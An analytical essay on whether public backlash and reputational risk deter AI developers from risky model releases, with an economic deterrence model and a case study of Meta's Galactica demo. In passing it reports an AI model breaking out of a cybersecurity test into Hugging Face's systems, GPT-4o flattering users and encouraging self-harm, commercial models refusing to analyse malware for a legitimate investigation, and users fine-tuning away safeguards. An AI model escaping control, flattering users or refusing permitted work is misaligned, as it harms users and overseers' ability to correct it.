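# Public backlash and reputational risk as checks on AI developers' release decisions

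## What is decided at release, and who can punish a developer for it

After a company or research group trains an AI model, that developer usually decides who may use it and on what terms. Governments have started to take part in these decisions, largely through voluntary schemes. Much of the remaining outside pressure comes from backlash, meaning public criticism of a release by users, experts, journalists, customers or politicians.

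Backlash can make a developer quickly withdraw a demo while the model itself stays available. In November 2022 Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientific work, on the web as a public demo. It produced plausible falsehoods, and after an outcry Meta took the demo down, three days after launch, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Meta said in a statement quoted in VICE's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* that it had paused the demo and that the models were still available to researchers. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that the model's code remained open to anyone. In 2026 the largest version could still be downloaded from Meta's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, which showed 701 downloads in the previous month.

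The outcry led Meta to take down the Galactica demo, the easiest way to use the model. The model itself stayed in circulation because Meta had released it separately and could not take it back.

### The forms of release

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which turn an input into an output. Galactica's largest version has 120 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 240 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model without the developer's servers or permission.

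*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar scale with seven levels. The finer distinctions concern things like training data and code. Four forms of release are enough to describe what a developer can still undo.

**Internal use** means that the developer keeps the model on its own machines, for its own staff and systems. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. The developer can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but can't undo what the model has already done. That limit matters more than it used to. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. The decision to use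 a model internally therefore already has consequences for people outside the company. Some employees seem to agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), relaying a story by Axios, reported fears among staff at both companies that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely.

With **hosted access**, people use the model through a website, an app or an API (a channel through which other software sends it requests), while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can watch for misuse, limit the number of requests, close an account, add a filter, swap in another version or end the service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the earlier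 version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A rollback like this stops future outputs from the withdrawn version, but it doesn't undo advice that people have already followed or remove text they have already saved. Meta could end Galactica's demo in a morning because it was also hosted.

When a developer gates a model, limiting access to approved researchers, its control after release depends on what the researchers receive. If they log in to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can revoke the login. If they download the weights, the developer can refuse new applicants but can do little about the copies already out. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloads because researchers share things within their circles and the developer can't fully see who passes weights to whom. Gating still makes access harder for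 casual users.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone may download them. The licence may legally restrict what people do with the model (Galactica's forbids commercial use), but the model will run even if they break it. The developer can delete its own download page, or publish a better version and hope that people switch.

A developer can also move through these forms in stages. Solaiman notes that OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, studying possible harms along the way. Staging is attractive because the irreversible step comes last, after critics have had some time to respond.

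### Why nobody can recall open weights

Released model weights are harder to recall than a faulty car, because people can make any number of copies and those copies keep no connection to the developer. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats removal as a real barrier to many casual malicious users. Someone more determined can still use a copy hosted elsewhere or saved on a local drive. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o with its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed the gpt-oss-120b release in the same way.

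Flaws are harder to fix after release when a model's weights are open. If the developer of a hosted model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix at once. With open weights, each user chooses whether to install the new version, and users who like the flaw will keep the old one. Other companies may also have built products on the old version, and those products will have the same flaw.

Safeguards come in two kinds. Some are outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes these as trivial to disable on an open-weight model, since the user runs the software and can leave the filter out. Others are in the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. A user can remove these by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples the user chooses.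 Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Developers have some defences against this, but must put them in place before release. The best-supported one seems to be leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Singapore Consensus cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to acquiring related capabilities through fine-tuning as adding safeguards after training did. OpenAI also reported that versions of its gpt-oss models deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Size also helps a little, because few people own the hardware a very large model needs, although others can rent it.

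A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once the files are out, so fear of public anger can check the release only beforehand. Later anger can still hurt the developer and may change its next release.

### Who can withhold what

The people who can punish a developer want different things from it and can withhold different things, so "the public" is too vague a term for them.

| Audience | What it can withhold |
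| --- | --- |
| Users | Subscriptions, time and attention |
| Business customers | Contracts, and products built on the developer's model |
| Employees | Their work, and their silence |
| Researchers | Collaboration, endorsement and voluntary testing |
| Press | Friendly coverage, or the mercy of no coverage |
| Investors | Money, or money on good terms |
| Legislators | Political goodwill and the benefit of the doubt |

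Users are the largest of these audiences and perhaps the hardest to interpret. In June 2026, a youth-led movement called QuitGPT was urging people to delete ChatGPT (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). It objected to OpenAI's power and ambitions, and no particular model release had prompted it. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) gives figures showing that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had already dropped from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4% on 31 May. These figures don't separate disapproval from the appeal of a rival's better product. Also in June, TechSpot published *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), whose title adds that sentiment towards AI was getting worse, so AI use can evidently grow while opinion of it falls.

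Business customers can leave too, sometimes because a model is too cautious. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's model, it first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports that it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A developer that thinks only about its customers could reasonably conclude that it should loosen its safeguards.

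Employees know more than any outside audience, and developers compete hard for them. On 9 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Researchers had left with such warnings before, but according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, it was new for key staff still at the company to publicly endorse the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies then increased that attention.

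But employees are also the one audience that a developer can fire. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on the pace of frontier AI. That is one side's account. OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

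Researchers and journalists can withhold little money from a developer, but they matter because everyone else on the list learns from them. Scientists who tried Galactica found its errors, and Meta withdrew it, though it was a research demo with no product sales at stake. Investors mostly react to what they expect customers, courts and governments to do, so even a small boycott may have some influence at the right moment. QuitGPT was gaining attention while OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing, and people who might buy shares could read about both.

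### Reputation, liability and regulation

A reputational penalty is a developer's loss of customers, staff, investors or political goodwill because others trust it less. The term does not include fines and damages, even when they result from the same event.

Under legal liability, a person who claims to have been harmed must connect that harm to the developer in court, under an existing rule of law, and may win compensation. Regulation sets duties in advance that bind the developer regardless of public anger. A reputational penalty requires no claimant or statute, so it can follow within hours, even for legal conduct. For the same reason, it has no standard of proof or right of appeal, and nothing keeps it proportionate to the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes these pressures in its discussion of stolen model weights, noting that a thief, unlike a legitimate developer,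 would not face "the reputational, legal, or commercial constraints" that now give companies reasons to deploy safely.

In the United States, the boundary between legal and reputational penalties has become rather blurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to check their claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York and Illinois have followed, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sums up the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law requires disclosure, but the harm a disclosure does to a company will often be reputational, depending on who reads it and whether they care.

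Federal policy has relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 OpenAI said it would let the government review its models before release under a voluntary executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). By early August the White House had settled a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In October it published a joint commitment with several leading developers, which Londono sees as a path towards self-regulation (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). A developer that abandons a voluntary commitment mainly risks its reputation with those it made the commitment to.

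Calling the administration's arrangements "voluntary" may understate their force. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls them a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that developers need permission in practice. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If Conner is right, a developer of the most capable models in the United States has less freedom over release than Meta had in 2022, and some of what looks like concern for reputation may be caution towards a government that can harm it.

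### Embarrassing failures and catastrophic risks

Meta's Galactica model attributed nonexistent papers to real scientists. This is an embarrassing failure, meaning a harmful or foolish output that people see quickly, can easily show to others and can plainly trace to the model. Anyone could search for one of the papers, fail to find it and post a screenshot, and only Meta could be blamed.

A catastrophic risk is a small or unknown chance of very large harm, such as mass death or the crippling of vital systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models might help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The public had no visible failure to react to, because nobody had been hurt, the probability of harm was unknown, and the developers' own tests had raised the possibility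 without settling it. The same report notes that developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create, so a self-interested developer will tend to spend too little on preventing them.

Public anger has made a developer withdraw a demo that invented references. It is less clear whether fear of such anger would make a developer hold back a model that works and sells well but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. That fear may only deter developers from releases that would make them look foolish.

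## How the threat of a lost reputation could deter a release

In the early 1980s, economists explained why firms that could cheat their customers often don't. They were writing about ordinary goods whose quality buyers can't judge until they have paid. Their reasoning applies to AI well enough to show which releases a developer would hold back to protect its reputation.

### Why a firm with future sales keeps its quality up

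Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market with no courts to enforce promises. A firm whose managers care only about wealth promises high quality but can secretly supply something cheaper. Customers can only respond by no longer buying, but Klein and Leffler made that threat as strong as possible by assuming that if the firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and none of them comes back.

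The threat of losing customers deters a firm from cheating only if the firm earns a continuing profit on honest sales, and the present value of that profit (all future years added up, with later years counting for less) exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. When competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good version, an honest firm earns nothing extra, so it has nothing to lose when its customers leave and does better to cheat once and close. Customers therefore have to pay more than the product costs to make, an extra that Klein and Leffler call "protection money".

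Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived how large the extra must be. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the formula

price = C + r × (C − C₀)

where C is the cost of making the good version, C₀ is the cost of the worst version the firm could sell, and r is the interest rate per period. Suppose C is $100, C₀ is $60 and r is 10%. The price must then be at least $104. An honest firm earns $4 now and in every later period, which is worth $44 today. A cheat sells a $60 product for $104 and earns $44 once. At $104 the two come out level, and at any lower price the firm would rather cheat.

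Buyers in this example notice a cut in quality immediately. Shapiro also considered flaws that are hard to detect even after purchase, such as those in safety features. If buyers have a one-in-ten chance of noticing a cut in each period, the necessary premium rises tenfold, from $4 to $40. So reputation protects buyers least, or at the highest price, when they can't easily judge quality.

Parts of this theory suggest that AI developers should be fairly easy to deter. Many of their users pay by the month and can leave within weeks, and Klein and Leffler found that frequent repurchase makes the threat stronger. They also found that a growing firm needs less of a premium to stay honest, because the future sales it would lose are larger than its current ones. Money that a firm can't recover if it loses its customers also acts as collateral. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model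 can't recover that money if nobody will use the model, although it could still sell its chips.

Klein and Leffler expected reputation to fail where a dishonest seller can expand output at almost no extra cost. Their example was money, which governments usually issue for that reason. Software is more like money in this respect than most goods are, though a hosted model still needs computing power for every answer.

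The theory also depends on the firm having a future. If everyone knows which period will be a firm's last, no premium can keep it honest in that period, since it has no later sales to lose. Customers expect this and won't pay extra then, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The threat of a lost reputation therefore works only when nobody is sure which period will be the last. A developer about to run out of money is effectively in its last period, and one that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead of everyone else sees itself the same way. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make a similar point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI. They argue that if a sudden leap in AI let one company undermine its competitors or seize resources,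 the value of making that leap would have little to do with what customers thought of it.

### A condition for holding back

In Klein and Leffler's analysis, a firm that cheats is always caught, but a developer that releases a risky model may get away with it, because the harm may never happen or nobody may trace it to the model.

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must choose between releasing it now and holding back, whether to test it longer, limit access or shelve it. Call the extra profit from releasing now G. Let p be the chance, as the developer sees it, that the release leads to some particular harm, and let a be the chance that, if the harm happens, people establish the model's part in it. L is the reputational penalty that would follow. By releasing, the developer collects G for certain and loses L with probability p × a. So it holds back when

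**G < p × a × L**

With p and a both equal to 1, this is Klein and Leffler's rule again: the gain from cheating against the profits lost afterwards.

The condition is simplified in that it assumes a developer cares only about money and treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to losing $1 million for certain. It also leaves out fines and damages, which would strengthen the deterrent. People may also be angry about a release before it has hurt anyone. In that case the outcry itself is the harm, p and a are both close to 1, and L is the cost of the outcry alone.

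All the figures in the following table are invented. In each row the developer stands to gain $200 million by releasing.

| Case | p | a | L | p × a × L | Does the developer hold back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embarrassing failure | 0.5 | 1 | $600m | $300m | Yes |
| Catastrophe, firm worth $50bn | 0.001 | 0.5 | $50bn | $25m | No |
| Catastrophe, firm worth $1tn | 0.001 | 0.5 | $1tn | $500m | Yes |
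| The same, but the firm thinks the risk ten times lower | 0.0001 | 0.5 | $1tn | $50m | No |

Suppose a developer's model could fail embarrassingly, much as Galactica did when it invented references, and the developer has more sales at stake than Galactica's did. If there is a 50% chance of public ridicule and everyone would know whose model it was, the developer delays the release.

Now suppose the catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of it has an expected cost of $1 billion, five times what the developer gains, so weighing everyone's costs and benefits favors holding the model back. The $50 billion firm still releases it because, although the firm would lose everything if people traced the catastrophe to its model, it puts the expected cost of that outcome at only $25 million.

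Society's expected cost is forty times the firm's. The firm has an even chance of never being linked to the harm, which accounts for a factor of two, and the harm is twenty times what the firm is worth, which accounts for the rest. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that economists had used the same terms for culprits who escape detection and culprits who can't pay, and they propose to separate the two. Here, certain detection would solve only the first problem. It would raise the small firm's expected penalty to $50 million, still only a quarter of what the firm gains by releasing.

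The $1 trillion firm does hold back. With these figures, deterrence begins at a value of $400 billion, which is a plausible size for an AI company. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) gives Anthropic's valuation as $380 billion. This does not by itself show that the largest developers have enough to lose, or that only the small ones need watching.

Larger firms have more to lose, but they usually gain more from a release as well. Since L can't be more than the firm's whole value, the condition can hold only if G is a smaller fraction of that value than p × a. In the catastrophe rows where p is 0.001, p × a is 0.05%, so a firm of any size will go ahead with a release worth more than that share of its value. For a $1 trillion company, the threshold is $500 million. Such a company might well forgo a minor product that would gain it $200 million. If its flagship model were worth $10 billion, or 1%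 of its value, the expected penalty would be at most a twentieth of the gain.

The last row shows how much depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer could not learn from past releases whether a new kind of catastrophe has a chance of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and the people making the estimate have a $200 million incentive to choose the lower number. The estimate could be too low without any dishonesty. Askell and colleagues warn that a company may be overconfident, since even people who understand a system in technical detail find its safety hard to measure. A developer can also be overconfident about embarrassing failures, but an afternoon of trying to provoke them will usually correct that.

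### Why the penalty cannot exceed the firm's value

The idea of a ceiling on L comes from work on lawsuits. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way. In a larger example from the paper, an electricity company with assets of $100 million is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions in losses, but the company will weigh only the $100 million.

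In Shavell's model, such a company may build a plant that, from society's point of view, it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety, because each dollar spent on care saves it only a share of the harm prevented. Under a rule that makes the company pay for any accident it causes, it takes no care at all if its assets are below a certain level.

A developer can make the second mistake even if it was right to release. Suppose the $50 billion firm in the table could halve the risk of catastrophe by spending $100 million on further tests. The tests would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million but the firm's by only $12.5 million, so a firm that cared only about money would skip them.

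A lost reputation, like legal liability, can cost a developer no more than the firm is worth. The penalty is the loss of future profits, and the firm's value is roughly what investors would pay for all those profits, plus anything it could sell. Once customers, staff and investors have left, further public anger can't reduce its profits any more. The maximum loss is probably somewhat less than the firm's full value of $50 billion, which the table uses, because a ruined developer keeps its cash and can sell its chips and buildings.

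Reputation also can't make up for what liability fails to cover, because legal damages and lost trust both draw on the same assets. If courts took $30 billion from the $50 billion firm, it could lose at most another $20 billion through lost trust, so lawsuits and public anger together could not make it answer for $1 trillion. Askell and colleagues raise the same worry in a footnote, saying that a company can be expected to give catastrophic risks too little weight if its ability to pay limits what a catastrophe can cost it.

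Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, by which an injurer who took proper care owes nothing. A company can then avoid the whole penalty by being careful, which gives it a stronger incentive than if care only made an accident less likely. The public could copy this rule by forgiving careful developers and ruining careless ones, but it would need to know which developers had been careful, and most of the evidence is inside the companies.

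Only a legislature or a court can impose most of the remedies Shavell considers, which include compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for parent companies, direct safety rules and criminal penalties. None is perfect. Compulsory insurance, for example, can make a firm less careful if the insurer can't observe what the firm does. But unlike a boycott, a safety rule applies before the harm, and a prison sentence punishes people even when their company has nothing left to take.

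### The case that reputation is enough

Few people explicitly argue that a developer would avoid risking a catastrophe for fear of losing its reputation. The case has to be put together from the views of people who believe parts of it, and some of them have said those parts are not enough.

Askell and colleagues make the economic argument, drawing on research into product safety. Suppose companies know how safe their products are and customers can find out, either before release or by watching what goes wrong. Customers who care about safety will then refuse unsafe products or pay less for them. A company that releases an unsafe product will lose its good reputation and may face regulation and lawsuits. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore consider these consequences from the start. Most people who work at AI companies also don't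 want to hurt anyone, and Askell and colleagues expect such non-financial motives to favour caution far more often than they oppose it.

Each assumption constrains one quantity in the condition. If the company knows how safe its product is, its p is accurate. If customers can see what goes wrong, a is near 1. If the people harmed are the paying customers, L rises with the damage. All three assumptions roughly hold for an embarrassing failure. For a catastrophe, the third fails most clearly, because most of the victims would never have been customers. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars for a possible brake fault, which endangered drivers and also pedestrians, who had no purchase to withhold.

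They conclude that the existing incentives may be too weak. They also report that Microsoft, itself a developer, had asked for regulation of facial recognition. Without regulation, they say, safeguards against misuse might cost a company more to build than it would gain from them. The decency of the people involved can restrain them even without an angry public, but it is not a reputational check. Someone who would refuse to risk mass death even if nobody ever found out is acting on conscience.

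Meta has come closest to saying that developers can be left to decide how to release their models. In March 2024 it answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency preparing advice for the president on open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, Meta argued for a "spectrum of openness" on which developers choose how to release each model. It said that openness makes products safer because flaws in a closed model can go unnoticed for a long time. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, made the general case in the title of its submission to the same agency, *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024). Meta (2024) also reported that people across the US government were building tools on its open-weight model Llama 2. This use gives Meta a reason to care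 about its standing in Washington.

The argument about flaws has some force, because if thousands of outsiders can examine a model, they will find things the developer missed or kept quiet about. Harm is harder to attribute, because the developer has no record of what people do with a model they download and run on their own computers.

The larger difficulty is that Meta may lose little. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a firm stays honest to protect its profit on later sales, but a developer that gives its weights away makes no such profit on the model itself. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that Meta's Llama models brought it influence while its rivals made more money by selling access. Meta's profits come from other products, and they are at risk only if people punish the whole company. Klein and Leffler thought that a firm with many products would be especially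 trustworthy, but only if customers cheated on one product bought less of all the others. Many people seem unlikely to leave Instagram because a criminal had used a Meta model. If a catastrophe cost the $1 trillion firm in the table a tenth of its value, the expected penalty would fall from $500 million to $50 million and the firm would release the model.

Meta's estimate of p also seems low. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg writes that there are few precedents to show how likely biological and chemical misuse is. He adds that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has "rarely become a significant issue". That is a defensible reading of the past, but those bad actors didn't have a very capable AI model to help them. A developer that holds this view has little reason to fear the public's reaction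 to a disaster it doesn't expect.

Zuckerberg argues in the essay for a wider check than reputation. If everyone has powerful AI, he says, people and institutions with competing interests will keep one another in check. Meta has not left release decisions entirely to that balance. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that an independent board will approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them. Zuckerberg has said that such decisions should not be his alone, although Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) notes that he still controls the company. If the board is as independent as promised, it could matter a good deal, because it would replace Meta's estimate of the danger with its own and restrain releases whether or not the public was angry.

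Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the most developed argument. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes the company's hope of starting a "race to the top", in which its way of competing pushes the rest of the industry towards safety. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post as *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had "often caused the other companies to follow us", though not always.

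This is the same as Klein and Leffler's premium. If customers choose a developer because they trust it, each year's business adds to what it would lose by betraying them, so L rises. If buyers prefer a safe model, rivals also gain less from rushing out an unsafe one, so their G falls. Some evidence suggests that customers behave this way. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that the company's concern with safety was helping it win large business customers.

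Customers reward the safety they experience themselves. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of the idea, grants that unreliable models upset customers and that companies then hurry to fix them. In one case, a chief executive promised fixes on a Sunday. A bank that buys a coding assistant has good reason to want one that doesn't delete its files. But the bank gets no better service from a model that is ten times less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen, and may find that model more annoying if it refuses harmless questions about biology.

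Anthropic's own favourite example is its safety framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Other developers have since published similar ones. According to the same essay, Meta took 17 months to follow, a long time in this industry, and pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Dubach doubts whether the resemblance shows influence at all, since companies facing the same regulatory pressure might have written similar documents anyway.

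Besides relying on the race, Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). For most of these harms, p is small and disputed, and the damage could far exceed any company's value. A mandatory test that could block a release would bind even a developer that put p at zero.

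## The Galactica demo and how often public failures end in withdrawal

Meta's quick withdrawal of the Galactica demo in November 2022 was unusual. Organisations whose chatbots fail in public have mostly kept them running.

### From launch to withdrawal

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) built Galactica to help researchers who could no longer keep up with new papers. *Galactica* reports that scientists were submitting an average of 516 papers a day to a single preprint server. The team trained the model on 48 million papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias and scientific databases. It was supposed to write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles itself, rather than return a list of documents as a search engine does. The team also used it on their own paper, partly to recommend citations they had missed.

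Galactica's best-known failure came from the way it handled citations. The team marked each reference in the training text with special symbols, and the model learned to predict which work a passage would cite. Because it didn't look the work up in a catalogue, a wrong prediction still looked like a complete reference. Its predictions improved as the model got bigger but were still biased towards popular papers, and Meta warns on the download page that the model is especially likely to make things up on less-cited subjects.

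The team knew before launch that the model often got facts wrong. On an 817-question test of truthfulness, the largest version answered 26% of questions correctly, compared with 21% for OPT, an earlier Meta model, and 19% for BLOOM, another large open model. Taylor and colleagues described their score as still low, and wrote that anyone building a product on a language model would first need a way to check that its output was correct.

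On 15 November Papers with Code, the Meta project behind the model, announced on Twitter that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write wiki articles. The post, which appears in The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* (2022), invited people to "Explore and get weights", so Meta offered the demo and the download together. The post had no warning about accuracy, but according to Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense*, the website told users to verify what they read because the text might look authentic and confident and still be wrong.

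Within hours users were posting bad results. Someone who asked about linguistic prejudice got the claim that Black people "don't have a language of their own". Tristan Greene, a journalist at The Next Web, got the model to produce research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, which it recommended as a source of "dietary silicon". It also gave him instructions for making napalm in a bathtub, though he noted they were wrong. The demo's filters also blocked ordinary subjects. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, said searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

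Academics mostly tested Galactica on things they knew well. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus asked it for a wiki article about himself and judged 85% of the result incorrect, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Academics writing in The Conversation found that it used the right buzzwords from their fields but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They argued that if only an expert can spot the mistakes, the tool is useless for explaining anything to anyone else.

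The critics disagreed about what was wrong. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, feared that realistic but false text would slip into scientific papers and then be cited by others, and he thought a warning label was not enough to prevent this. The linguist Emily Bender objected to the whole idea, since in her view a language model has access only to patterns in how words are distributed, not to truth. A better launch would not have answered her objection, but it would have answered that of the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who blamed the marketing. He told CNET that Meta had promoted Galactica as a way to get facts when it behaved more like a fancy autocomplete game.

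Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. Papers with Code thanked the community for its feedback and said it had paused the demo "for now". But Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

LeCun compared Galactica to a driving assistant, which helps drivers without replacing them. He also said that people had long predicted mass misuse of language models, but not much had happened. The Decoder similarly noted that comparably powerful open models were already available and that no flood of fake news had followed. This was reasonable evidence about deliberate misuse up to 2022, but it did less to address Black's concerns, because he also worried that honest researchers would believe what they read.

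LeCun also told Greene that he obviously hadn't read the paper's section on toxicity and bias, which reported that Galactica scored better than its rivals. But the toxicity test used 5,000 randomly chosen prompts and scored continuations just 20 tokens (word fragments) long, whereas Greene had asked for whole papers on hateful subjects. A model could do well on that test and still write such papers when asked, so the scores didn't prove Greene wrong.

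Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, took a position between the two camps in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022). He supported the researchers, called their work impressive and asked critics for less vitriol. But he would have preferred Meta to assess the likely benefits and harms more thoroughly before putting the demo online, perhaps through limited-access trials. He praised the team for withdrawing the demo quickly.

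### What Meta took away

People could use Galactica in several ways, and most of them survived the week.

| Way to use Galactica | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Demo on the project's website | Meta switched it off on 17 November |
| Text box on the Hugging Face page of the largest version | A Hugging Face employee disabled it on 18 November |
| Weights in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters | Anyone could still download them |
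| Software package for running the models | Anyone could still install it |

The text box let visitors try the model in a browser without downloading it. The edit history kept by Hugging Face (2022) doesn't include a reason for disabling the text box, but the date suggests a connection. On 6 December an account called "mkardas", presumably Marcin Kardas, one of Galactica's makers, added a logo to the same page. So the team seems to have still been maintaining the download page three weeks after the outcry.

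In its statement, Meta described the models as available to researchers, but users didn't have to prove they were researchers. According to instructions on PyPI, a public library of Python software, a user could load the mid-sized version and generate text in three lines of code. That version has 6.7 billion parameters and takes up about 13 gigabytes, small enough to run on a good gaming computer.

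The withdrawal therefore mainly affected people who could use Galactica only through a browser. It probably did some good, because they were the people most likely to believe a false summary. It did almost nothing to stop people who wanted to mass-produce fake papers, since they needed only modest programming skills to keep using the model.

Three people at Meta later gave different explanations of what had gone wrong. Joelle Pineau, its vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat in 2023 that the company had withdrawn the demo so that people would not be misled into using it. She said the gap between what people expected and what the research could do was too big, and that Meta should have published a guide to responsible use. LeCun told CNET that the team was "distraught by the vitriol on Twitter", according to Gizmodo. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, wrote that eight overstretched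 people had released a demo of a base model "without checks" (reproduced in Willison, 2023). A base model has learned only to continue text and has had no further training in how to respond to people.

These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that it took little pressure to end the demo. Once a demo has failed in public, its developer only has to weigh further criticism against the value of carrying on. A Meta spokesperson had said that there were "no product plans" for Galactica, so no revenue was at stake. Taylor says the team had hoped to learn what scientists would ask a language model, but journalists were asking it about other things, so that benefit was disappearing too. The unhappiness of eight employees may have been enough reason to withdraw the demo.

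The episode also seems to have affected Meta's next release. When someone asked LeCun in 2023 why researchers had to fill in a form to get Llama, he cited the reaction to Galactica.

### Why ChatGPT stayed online

Microsoft had a similar experience in March 2016 with Tay, a chatbot it put on Twitter. Users soon got Tay to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of documented chatbot failures, includes an exchange in which a user asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened. Tay replied that it "was made up" and added a clapping emoji.

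Unlike Galactica, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 stayed online despite criticism. Meta released it as a public demo in August 2022, three months before Galactica. The chatbot, which could search the internet, also made offensive and untrue statements. When a user asked it who was a terrorist, it named Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician. When the user then asked who she was, it correctly described her as a former member of the European Parliament.

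OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta withdrew Galactica. Like Galactica, ChatGPT generated made-up facts in fluent, confident prose. OpenAI acknowledged this in its announcement and called the problem "challenging" to fix, according to VentureBeat. The chatbot reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

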